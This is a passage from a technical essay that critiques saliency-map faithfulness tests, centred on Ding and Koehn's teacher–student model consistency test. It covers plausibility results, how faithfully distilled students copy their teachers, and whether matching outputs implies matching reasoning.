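|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, vanilla gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, vanilla gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
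| Transformer, vanilla gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

Random scores would pass about half the time. The vanilla gradient passed less often than that for the LSTM on every dataset, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did much better in most cases. The method of combining embedding dimensions also mattered. When Ding and Koehn used the vector norm instead of gradient times input, SmoothGrad's pass rate for the Transformer on Winobias fell from 0.994 to 0.437.

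A map can pass and still leave it unclear what the model did. One PTB example begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The Transformer student correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery" rather than to the subject, "fact". Because "recovery" is also singular, the maps met the condition. Perhaps the model relied on "recovery" and got the right answer by luck, or perhaps all three methods were wrong.

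### Changing the nouns

The second test, input consistency, keeps the model fixed and changes the sentence. Ding and Koehn took pairs such as "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and correlated the saliency maps of the two sentences. The nouns differ but their genders don't, so they argue that a model should reach its prediction in the same way for both. They used only the two template datasets, where such swaps are easy to make, with 24 templates from Syneval and 254 from Winobias.

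This test also assumes that a model reasons in the same way about similar sentences when it gives them the same prediction. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed that assumption in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* and named Ding and Koehn's paper among those that rely on it. They pointed out that with two possible answers, even a model that reasoned at random would give both sentences the same answer half the time. If the maps differ, the model may have reasoned differently about the two sentences, in which case a faithful method should give different maps.

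Ju and colleagues supported this with an experiment that doesn't need a saliency method. They built a two-part model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The first part selects about 20 per cent of the words, and the second makes the prediction from those words alone, so it is clear which words the prediction came from. They then searched for small rewordings that kept the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. For 31.8 per cent of the reviews, they found a rewording that changed 10 per cent of the words and left no overlap between the old and new selections. With 20 per cent of the words changed, this rose to 50.5 per cent of the reviews.

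These are worst cases, because Ju and colleagues searched for them, and swapping "nun" for "woman" is a much gentler change. The objection still applies to the model consistency test, arguably with more force, because that test changes the entire model. In Ding and Koehn's favour, distillation trains the student to match a probability for every word in the vocabulary, a much stricter requirement than matching one of two labels. However, the tag they explained has only two possible values.

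### Changing the model

The table below gives the average correlations for maps that explain the expected tag. The four left columns compare teacher and student on the same sentence. The two right columns, marked "nouns", compare the teacher's maps before and after the nouns changed.

| | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias | Syneval (nouns) | Winobias (nouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, vanilla gradient | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.082 | 0.532 | 0.447 |
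| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.190 | 0.071 | 0.481 | 0.560 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.256 | 0.435 | 0.736 | 0.735 |
| QRNN, vanilla gradient | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.226 | 0.566 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.043 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.184 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.259 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.303 | 0.448 | 0.499 |
| Transformer, vanilla gradient | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.104 | 0.367 | 0.545 |
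| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.584 | 0.598 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.604 | 0.775 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.239 | 0.450 | 0.219 | 0.310 | 0.521 | 0.542 |

Most of the teacher–student correlations are low. Only SmoothGrad on the Transformer stays above 0.55, with a range of 0.57 to 0.69 including the maps for the other tag. The vanilla gradient on the same pair of models has correlations of only 0.10 to 0.29. SmoothGrad on the QRNN has 0.01 to 0.14, which is close to no correlation.

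Changing the model lowered the correlation more than changing the nouns did, except for the vanilla gradient on the QRNN with Syneval, where changing the nouns lowered it slightly more. The size of the gap varied widely. On Winobias, the correlation for the LSTM's vanilla gradient maps was 0.447 when the nouns changed and 0.082 when the student replaced the teacher. For SmoothGrad on the QRNN with Syneval, the figures were 0.166 and 0.144. Those maps were already unstable with a single model, so the low teacher–student correlation is little evidence either way on whether the student reasons like the teacher. Either SmoothGrad is a poor method for that network, or the network treats similar sentences very differently.

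The averages also appear to include sentences where teacher and student predicted different tags. In the code they released, Ding and Koehn saved maps for both tags on every test example, and their correlations fit this. The probabilities of the two tags add up to 1, so for any word embedding $e$,

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{sg}}}{\partial e} = -\frac{\partial p_{\text{pl}}}{\partial e}$$

Switching from one tag to the other therefore flips the sign of every vanilla gradient score for both teacher and student, which leaves the correlation between their scores unchanged. The average correlations for the two tags should then be equal if they cover the same sentences. They agree to within 0.001 for all three architectures on all four datasets, which would be a strange coincidence if each average covered only the sentences where the model had predicted that tag. The argument for the test assumes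 that the student's outputs match the teacher's, so sentences where their predictions differ should have been left out, or at least counted separately.

### Why did the most reduced student agree best?

Ding and Koehn noticed that the Transformer student had the highest correlations even though it had been reduced the most. It lost 61 per cent of its teacher's parameters, while the LSTM and QRNN students each lost less than a fifth. It also fell furthest behind its teacher at predicting text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 39 per cent higher, against 11 per cent for the LSTM and 14 per cent for the QRNN. If a smaller reduction made a student more like its teacher, the Transformer should have had the lowest correlations.

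Averaging each row over the four datasets shows that the puzzle is narrower than it looks:

| | Parameters removed | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 19.8% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| QRNN | 12.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | 61.1% | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

With the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients, the Transformer does about as well as the QRNN and worse than the LSTM. It comes out ahead only with SmoothGrad. This is hard to explain by the Transformer student copying its teacher's reasoning especially well, because the same teacher and student produced all three numbers in that row. One would expect some sign of such close copying with the other two methods too, unless both are bad at describing Transformers.

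Ding and Koehn suggest a reason why maps for LSTMs and QRNNs might be worse in general. The influence of an early word has to pass through every later step in those networks, and the gradient may fade on the way. A Transformer's attention avoids this. They proposed this to explain plausibility on the long CoNLL passages, and they note that the gap in model consistency is also largest there. But the explanation doesn't fit the vanilla gradient results on CoNLL. Fading gradients should hurt that method too, yet the LSTM's maps agree about as well as the Transformer's, at 0.301 and 0.289.

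Another possibility is that SmoothGrad gives the Transformer very simple maps. It nearly always ranks the right kind of noun above the wrong kind, and if most of the weight falls on those few nouns, maps from two Transformers could match even if the models had little else in common. The LSTM results show that ranking the nouns correctly isn't enough to make the maps match. On Winobias, SmoothGrad passed the plausibility test 98 per cent of the time for the LSTM teacher and 95 per cent for its student, but the two models' maps correlated at only 0.07. The maps were mostly similar for "bride" and "son" but differed for the rest of the sentence. Simple maps can therefore explain the Transformer result only if SmoothGrad gives the other words little weight, which can't be determined from the published averages.

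Ding and Koehn also trained a Transformer with the student's exact architecture but no teacher, though they report only its size and perplexity. If its SmoothGrad maps also correlated with those of the student's teacher at around 0.6, distillation would not explain the student's high score.

The test is better for comparing methods on one pair of models than for comparing architectures. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were tested on the same QRNN teacher and student, so the gap between their correlations, 0.07 and 0.30, can't come from the student alone. But the method with the higher correlation may not be the more faithful one. If the two QRNNs reach their predictions differently, a faithful method would show the difference, and a less sensitive method would score higher by missing it.

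### Students with better maps than their teachers

Ding and Koehn also ran the plausibility and input consistency tests on the students, using the saliency method that had done best for each architecture. The students' maps were often as good as the teachers' and sometimes much better. The QRNN student, which had one layer fewer than its teacher, improved most. With Integrated Gradients, plausibility rose from 0.797 for the teacher to 0.981 for the student on Syneval, and from 0.768 to 0.974 on Winobias. Input consistency for the expected tag rose from 0.448 to 0.733 on Syneval and from 0.499 to 0.891 on Winobias.

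The results for the other two architectures were more mixed. SmoothGrad's input consistency for the Transformer rose from 0.775 to 0.932 on Winobias but fell from 0.604 to 0.569 on Syneval. The LSTM's plausibility on Winobias fell slightly, from 0.984 to 0.948.

This result is a problem for using the student as a reference. The pass rate rose from 0.797 for the teacher to 0.981 for the student, so for at least 18 per cent of the sentences, the student's map passed and the teacher's did not. The two sets of maps will then almost inevitably differ, which counts against Integrated Gradients in the model consistency test. Integrated Gradients may describe a three-layer QRNN accurately and a four-layer one badly, in which case the method has a real fault, but the fault is in the teacher's maps and the student's are good. Or the student may rely on the nouns more directly than its teacher does,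 and Integrated Gradients may describe both models correctly. The correlation is symmetrical, so it would be the same in either case.

The second explanation is quite plausible for a shallower network, which has fewer steps for combining words. If it is right, the students whose maps look best to people may resemble their teachers least.

### Conclusions and later use

Ding and Koehn concluded that a saliency map is trustworthy only when it does well on both plausibility and faithfulness, and that researchers should run checks like theirs before using a map to learn about a model. They stressed that even small changes to a model's configuration can change its maps, and they found no clear pattern in the results from a range of smaller Transformers they trained. They therefore advised testing a method on the exact model of interest and not generalising the results to other models.

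That advice is in some tension with the model consistency test, which compares saliency maps from two configurations and counts a difference between them against the method. The paper labels one QRNN example, where teacher and student got very different maps, a case of "low model faithfulness", but its discussion of the example concludes that such maps can change when the configuration changes. The data support this more cautious claim better than they support the label.

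The paper's stated limits mostly concern the datasets. The plausibility test covers only the nouns in the two sets, each kind of agreement needs new test sentences, and all the text is in English. They don't include the possibility that a student might reason differently from its teacher.

Few researchers seem to have used the test since, and no later study appears to have repeated the teacher–student comparison on language models. The test now appears mainly in surveys. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, call it a "meaningful test" of whether explanations capture a model's reasoning, and say that low model consistency suggests sensitivity to configuration, "undermining faithfulness". They do not question the assumption that the student reasons like its teacher.

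Critics have mostly targeted the related tests that change the input. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024), citing Ju and colleagues, says that robustness to altered inputs is not a formally accepted measure of faithfulness, because the model's reasoning may have changed along with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. It says researchers rely on indirect measures that make different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary by model or task.

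## How closely a student copies its teacher

The model consistency test assumes that the student's outputs match the teacher's. In most experiments, however, the two still differ considerably, and much of their agreement would exist without any distillation.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A student can be as accurate as its teacher and still give different answers, so fidelity needs its own measures. Stanton and colleagues use two. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the two models have the same most probable answer. For $n$ inputs, with $z^t_{i}$ and $z^s_{i}$ for the teacher's and student's logits on input $i$, it is

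$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_j z^t_{ij} = \arg\max_j z^s_{ij}\Big\}$$

Predictive KL divergence compares all the probabilities, not just the top answer:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_j(z^t_i)\,\log\frac{p_j(z^t_i)}{p_j(z^s_i)}$$

The divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities is zero when the two sets are identical. It grows when the student gives low probability to answers to which the teacher gives high probability.

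In the earlier three-word vocabulary, the teacher gave "are", "have" and "is" probabilities of about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. A student that gives them 86, 13 and 1 per cent has a KL divergence from the teacher of about 0.002. For a student that gives them 55, 5 and 40 per cent, the divergence is about 0.48. Both students rank "are" first, as the teacher does, but the second gives the singular "is" a much higher probability than "have", so it has not learned from the teacher's probabilities that a plural subject takes a plural verb.

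Real models can also match a teacher's top choice more often while being further from its full output distribution. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared two ways of training a language model. One produced a model with higher top-1 agreement with the teacher (94.25 per cent against 93.82) but also a larger divergence from it (0.0172 against 0.0147), measured with a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

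A student's accuracy does not establish how closely it copies its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that agreement with the teacher was a poor guide to a student's accuracy. On one set of arithmetic problems, the rank correlation between the two was −0.63. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that retaining the teacher's test score should not be the default evidence that distillation has succeeded.

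High agreement can also arise without any copying. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models trained independently, with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60 per cent of inputs, while the middle one must agree with the strongest on at least 70 per cent because both are often right. The middle model is still not a better distillation of the strongest, since it never saw that model's outputs. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues distilled a second student in the same way from a different teacher and measured its agreement with the first teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from learning the task well and not from copying that teacher.

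### Why students fall short

Distillation can produce a near-perfect copy when the problem is easy. Stanton and colleagues trained a teacher, the small image network LeNet-5, on only 200 handwritten digits so that it would make plenty of errors for a student to copy. The teacher was about 85 per cent accurate. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student and teacher agreed on over 99 per cent of the test set.

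They got a very different result with ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement between student and teacher on the test set stayed below 80 per cent, even after they added many artificial images. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible with the teacher's weights. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which could happen only because it had failed to copy the teacher fully. The student's accuracy fell as the copy improved.

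The gap also appears in text models. An LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative was distilled into another LSTM of the same design. The two agreed on 86.5 per cent of reviews and gave opposite answers on the rest. They clearly had a lot in common, since models with their accuracies, 79.4 and 80.4 per cent, would have agreed on only about 68 per cent of reviews if their errors were unrelated.

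One possible cause is a lack of identifiability, meaning that many students could match the teacher on the training inputs but differ from it elsewhere. If this were the main problem, more varied inputs should solve it. Stanton's team tried rotated, recoloured, blended and artificial images with a teacher made of five networks. The best combination brought test agreement to 86 per cent, against 84.5 per cent for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Photographs the teacher had never seen also helped only slightly.

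The other possible cause, which turned out to be the bigger problem, is optimisation. Training may fail to find a good copy even on the inputs it uses. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on only 79 per cent of the student's own training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000 passes. Adding varied images gives the student more information about the teacher but makes the teacher harder to match. With the most heavily altered images, agreement on the training images fell to about 60 per cent.

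They then started the student part of the way towards the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ from random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a different and worse solution. At 0.375, it reached the teacher's solution, with almost complete agreement. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not change agreement, which was 77 per cent either way. A good copy therefore existed, but ordinary training did not reach it unless the student started much closer to the teacher's trained weights.

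True labels add another source of disagreement, which is why these experiments mostly left them out. With weight $\alpha$ on the true label and a temperature of 1, the probabilities that minimise the distillation loss for a single input are

$$p^s_j = \alpha\, y_j + (1-\alpha)\, p^t_j$$

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 30 per cent to the right answer and 60 per cent to a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is one half. The student that minimises the loss then assigns 65 per cent to the right answer and 30 per cent to the wrong one, so its top answer differs from the teacher's.

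### How much agreement comes from the teacher

For the different-teacher control, Stanton and colleagues report that students distilled from another teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, training 4,189 models on images, audio and text.

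The researchers compare the distilled student with two controls. The first is an independent student trained only on the true labels. When it has the teacher's architecture, it also starts from the teacher's initial weights but sees the training data in a different order. The second control learns from a fake teacher that gives every class the same probability. This keeps the form of the distillation loss, including its tendency to make a model less confident, but removes everything specific to the real teacher. The researchers count a property as transferred only if, on most of their measures, the distilled student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are.

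The table shows the percentage of test inputs on which each model's top answer differed from the teacher's. For the distilled students, 90 per cent of the loss weight was on matching the teacher. The fake-teacher column gives the best result from three loss weights.

| Teacher and student | Independent | Fake teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 15.3 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
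| The same, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6 | 19.5 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 49.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, ImageNet | 26.4 | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| Nano-GPT to Nano-GPT, Shakespeare | 24.6 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| Nano-GPT to Pico-GPT, Shakespeare | 25.2 | 25.2 | 21.4 |

In the first row, distillation had almost no effect. In the third, which used a smaller student, the real teacher produced slightly less agreement than the fake one. On these photographs from 200 classes, an experimenter could not tell whether the student had copied its teacher at all just from seeing that it was about as accurate as an independent model, or that it agreed with its teacher half the time.

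The failures occurred because the TinyImageNet teacher had fitted its training images almost perfectly, with 99.98 per cent accuracy and very high confidence. Its soft labels were therefore nearly identical to the true labels, and the student could learn little else from them. When the researchers trained the teacher on randomly altered images, it fitted them less closely, its soft labels reflected more of its own tendencies, and the student copied noticeably more of the teacher's behaviour.

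Language models are in a better position, because no model can predict the next word or character with near certainty. Nano-GPT and Pico-GPT are small Transformers that predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, and Pico-GPT is half as wide. Distillation removed about 26 per cent of the disagreement with the teacher for the full-size student and 15 per cent for the half-width one. Both reductions were statistically solid for all three teachers, but both students still differed from their teacher on roughly one character in five.

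### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that when students did copy their teacher, they copied its errors more than its correct predictions. For Pico-GPT, distillation raised agreement by up to 1.9 percentage points on characters the teacher had predicted correctly, and by up to 6.3 points on those it had got wrong. The teacher was wrong about 43 per cent of the time, so roughly 70 per cent of the extra agreement came from its mistakes. The imbalance grew with the size of the student. As they widened the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to the full width, the gain in agreement rose about 2.4 times on correct predictions and more than five times on wrong ones.

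The formula for the ideal student explains part of this. The true label and the teacher both raise the student's probability for the right answer, and an independent student gets most of that increase from the label alone. Only the teacher raises the probability of a wrong answer. Agreement also has less room to rise on the teacher's correct predictions, because any competent model already agrees with many of them.

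Mason-Williams's team regard the tilt as a safety problem, and it is one for anyone deploying the student. But it helps the model consistency test, because shared mistakes are harder to explain without copying than shared correct answers are. Two models can both predict a plural verb after "companies" because both have learned English.

They also tested whether students would copy a deliberate error, by training a teacher on text in which every "the" had become "tha". They then gave models ordinary prompts ending in "th". The teacher continued with "a" 454 times and "e" 285 times, while an independent model averaged 106 for "a" and 665 for "e". A student with 90 per cent of its loss weight on the teacher averaged 436 and 344, so it had copied the error almost completely. A student with only 10 per cent of the weight on the teacher behaved like the independent model.

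*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) reports a more favourable result from particle physics. It distilled six teachers into five small students to identify whether a spray of particles in a collider came from a top quark. In all 30 pairings, the distilled student had a lower KL divergence from its teacher than the same student trained alone, by more than half on average. Each distilled student also repeated more of its teacher's false alarms. The students passed a test close to the different-teacher control as well. When two teachers disagreed about a background spray, a student was more likely to accept it wrongly if its own teacher had done so.

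Their task has only two classes and 1.2 million training examples, which probably makes copying easier. Even so, a Transformer with about a thousand parameters was too small to benefit from distillation, and was as far from its teacher with it as without it. Student fidelity seems to depend so much on the task, the teacher and the student's size that it has to be measured for each new pair of models.

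### The students in the 2021 test

Ding and Koehn give one measure of how good their students were, perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the word that actually comes next:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A model that always had to guess among 18 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 18. The Transformer teacher's was 17.97 and its student's 24.92. The same four-layer model trained without a teacher had 28.96. Distillation therefore closed

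$$\frac{28.96-24.92}{28.96-17.97} \approx 37\%$$

of the gap between the small model and the teacher. On the logarithmic scale, which is closer to what training minimises, it closed about 31 per cent. Put another way, the student gave the actual next word about 72 per cent of the probability that the teacher gave it, as a geometric average, and the undistilled model about 62 per cent. There is no such calculation for the LSTM or QRNN, because the paper doesn't report an undistilled version of either student.

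Distillation closed a third of the gap, but some of that improvement might have been possible without a teacher. Ding and Koehn also trained an eight-layer Transformer with narrower feed-forward layers and the same number of parameters (96 million). Its perplexity without distillation was 27.01, so rearranging the parameters gained nearly half as much as distillation did.

A bigger difficulty is that perplexity compares a model with the text, not with its teacher. In the Shakespeare experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, perplexity could improve with little change in agreement with the teacher, and agreement could improve while perplexity got worse. Their test loss is the logarithm of perplexity. For Nano-GPT, the fake teacher lowered the loss from 1.559 to 1.507, most of the way to the 1.496 that the best real distillation achieved, but hardly changed agreement with the real teacher.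 For Pico-GPT, heavy distillation raised the loss from 1.473 to 1.496, while disagreement with the teacher fell from 25.2 to 21.4 per cent. Ding and Koehn's student probably gained less from the general regularizing effect of soft labels, because Wikipedia is a much larger training set than Shakespeare, but the 37 per cent still doesn't measure how closely the student copies its teacher.

The test requires the student and teacher to agree on the tags whose saliency maps it compares. Ding and Koehn do not report how often the two models agree, but their plausibility results allow a rough lower bound on disagreement in two cases.

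The overall pass rate is an average of the pass rates for the two tags, weighted by how often the model chose each. On Winobias, the LSTM student's SmoothGrad maps passed 95.0 per cent of the time when it chose the feminine tag, 90.4 per cent when it chose the masculine, and 94.8 per cent overall. If $f$ is the share of feminine predictions, then

$$0.950f + 0.904(1-f) = 0.948$$

which gives $f \approx 0.96$, or at least 0.93 after allowing for rounding. The teacher chose the feminine tag for only 58.4 per cent of the same sentences. The two must therefore have chosen different tags for at least 35 per cent of them. The same reasoning for the QRNN gives a student that chose the feminine tag at least 96 per cent of the time and a teacher that did so 71.5 per cent of the time, so they differed on at least 24 per cent. For the Transformer, the published figures are too close together to give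 a useful bound.

Both bounds depend on small differences between published numbers, so a misprint could make either one wrong. As a check, applying the method to the LSTM teacher gives 57 per cent, close to the published 58.4. If the bounds are right, the first premise failed for a large part of Winobias, so the LSTM's very low SmoothGrad correlation there (0.07) is weaker evidence about SmoothGrad.

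Some of the disagreement may come from the probes that produce the tags, which had to be fitted to each model after distillation. Winobias also makes disagreement easy, because "she" and "he" are equally acceptable. If a teacher gives the feminine tag a probability of 48 per cent and a student gives it 55 per cent, they choose different tags, though the KL divergence between them is only about 0.01. Reporting both tag agreement and KL divergence would show whether the models' probabilities differ substantially or are just on opposite sides of the 50 per cent cutoff.

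### Keeping only the agreed predictions

Excluding inputs on which the teacher and student choose different answers removes the most obvious violations of the first premise. For example, if the teacher predicts "plural" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and the student predicts "singular", we would expect a faithful method to produce different saliency maps for them, so the difference should not count against the method.

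The sentences that remain are not a representative sample, though. Agarwal and colleagues grouped their inputs by how much probability the teacher assigned to the true class. In the groups where the teacher was most confident, every student agreed with it, with or without distillation. Distillation made a difference on the harder inputs. Filtering for agreement therefore keeps most of the easy inputs and drops many of the hard ones, so a good average on the remaining sentences may not hold for those people most want explained. That average should at least come with the share of inputs kept.

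With only two tags, many pairs will also pass the filter by chance, especially on Syneval, where the models are barely more accurate than guessing. A stricter filter could require a small KL divergence between the models' next-word probabilities, which cover the whole vocabulary and are what the student trained on. That would catch a student that tags "companies" as plural but otherwise predicts quite different words from the teacher.

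Even a strict filter for agreement does not show that the student got its answer from the teacher. After distillation, Pico-GPT agreed with its teacher on 78.6 per cent of characters, while a version trained without the teacher's outputs agreed on 74.8 per cent. At least two-thirds of the predictions that passed the filter for the distilled student would therefore also have passed it for the independent one.

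## Whether matching outputs means matching reasoning

A student could match all of its teacher's answers but reach them differently. The model consistency test therefore also relies on the model assumption, which is that models with the same predictions reason alike. How plausible this is depends on what "the same predictions" covers.

### Three grades of sameness

The weakest grade is equal accuracy. Researchers call a collection of models that do about equally well on a task a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define it as

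$$R = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $F$ is the class of models considered, $L$ is the loss, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Two models in such a set can still give different answers, just as a student can differ from an equally accurate teacher.

Matching outputs on test data is a stronger condition. The models give the same probabilities for every input checked, but they may differ on other inputs. Functional equivalence is stronger still, because it requires the outputs to match on every possible input, including strings of words that nobody would write.

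The soft-label part of the distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's on every training input. The experimenter hopes that this match carries over to new inputs of the same kind, but the loss does not depend on how the models behave on other kinds of input or on what happens inside either model. The true-label part, if there is one, measures only how well the student predicts the correct labels.

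### Two sorting programs

Even functional equivalence leaves room for different processes. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and compares each with those already in order, starting from the largest, until it finds the right place. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly comparing the two front numbers. Both programs return the same result for every list. But on the list 2, 5, 7, 9, which is already in order, they make different comparisons:

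| Comparisons involving | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Merge sort | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The two programs should have different maps over the four numbers if the scores are meant to show how much work the program did on each number, and the table gives the correct map for each. If the scores are meant to show how the output depends on each number, the maps should be the same, since changing a number affects both outputs in the same way. For instance, replacing the 7 with a 1 makes both programs return 1, 2, 5, 9.

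Most saliency methods give scores that depend only on the function a model computes. Occlusion and Shapley values use only a model's outputs. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use derivatives with respect to the input, and two models that compute the same function have the same derivatives. Grad-CAM and attention weights are exceptions because they use values from inside the network.

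The usual definition of faithfulness refers to how the model reached its prediction, which seems to favour the first kind of score. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) instead define it as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input, and argue that this definition leaves much unspecified. The evaluation criteria they analyse use only the model's scores for the original input and for altered versions of it. Any such criterion must therefore rate a map the same for two functionally equivalent models, even if their internal workings differ.

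The sorting programs therefore refute the model assumption as worded, but they barely weaken the model consistency test for most saliency methods. The test could instead assume only that the two models' outputs depend on the input in the same way, which is always true of functionally equivalent models. The next case is more serious because distilled students are not functionally equivalent to their teachers.

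### Two redundant words

Suppose that "dull" and "tedious" always appear together in film reviews or not at all. Classifier A calls a review negative if it contains "dull" and ignores every other word. Classifier B does the same with "tedious". These are their outputs, with 1 for negative:

| The review contains | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 1 |
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Only "dull" | 1 | 0 |
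| Only "tedious" | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows never occur in natural text, so A and B agree on every review in any test set. If A is the teacher and B the student, student fidelity is perfect. But occlusion deletes one word at a time, which produces the inputs on which A and B differ. It gives "dull" a score of 1 for A and 0 for B, and "tedious" a score of 0 for A and 1 for B. Each map is correct for its own model, but in a seven-word review where the other five words score zero, the correlation between the maps is about −0.17, so a faithful method fails the test.

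A method that uses only natural text would pass, but only by being less informative. Lundberg and Lee define Shapley values using the model's expected output given some of the words. Suppose 10 per cent of reviews contain the pair. If either word is present, the other must be too, so by this definition each word gets 0.45 for both classifiers. The maps agree, but each gives half the credit to a word that its classifier ignores. If we take the usual shortcut of filling in missing words from other reviews, A's scores become 0.9 for "dull" and 0 for "tedious", B's are the other way round, and the maps disagree again.

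Perfect redundancy is rare, but the problem can arise without it. If one of the words appeared without the other in 5 per cent of reviews, A and B would still agree on 95 per cent. Stanton and colleagues' film-review student disagreed with its teacher on more than 5 per cent of reviews, so a student could easily rely on a completely different cue from its teacher without disagreeing with it more than usual.

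Real models can also do surprisingly well without a cue that people would consider essential. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64 per cent of the time. A student that ignored the questions but otherwise copied this model exactly would also agree with it 64 per cent of the time, and on many of those items you couldn't tell from the answers which of the two had used the question.

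### Models trained to differ inside

The redundant words are hypothetical, but the model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate a base model with different attention weights is real. For each input, the imitator's loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The predictions of the imitator and the base model are $\hat y_a$ and $\hat y_b$, and their attention weights are $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$. TVD is total variation distance, which for two classes is the absolute difference between the probabilities the two models give to either class. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the two models' attention weights apart.

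The results below use TVD to compare predictions and Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare attention weights. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.693.

| | Predictions, no push | Attention, no push | Predictions, with push | Attention, with push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia records | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
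| Short review sentences | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Full film reviews | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Large changes in attention reduced agreement between the predictions by less than one percentage point. This isn't very surprising for the film reviews, because an average of 179 words contribute to a single number, and many different weightings can produce the same total.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that such imitators exist for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true account of a prediction. They left open when such imitators can be found, and they did not claim that the model always needs the attention being changed. Attention was easy to change on the short review sentences partly because it hardly mattered there. A model with equal weights on all words had an F1 score of 0.822, against 0.831 with learned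 weights.

The "no push" columns support the model assumption more. With $\lambda$ at zero, the imitator was an ordinary student that learned only to match predictions, yet its attention stayed close to the base model's. Some of that similarity would probably have arisen even without learning to match predictions, since the two models had the same architecture, and on the short sentences even models trained separately from different starting weights had similar attention. Still, the large differences in attention appeared only when the imitator was deliberately trained to produce them.

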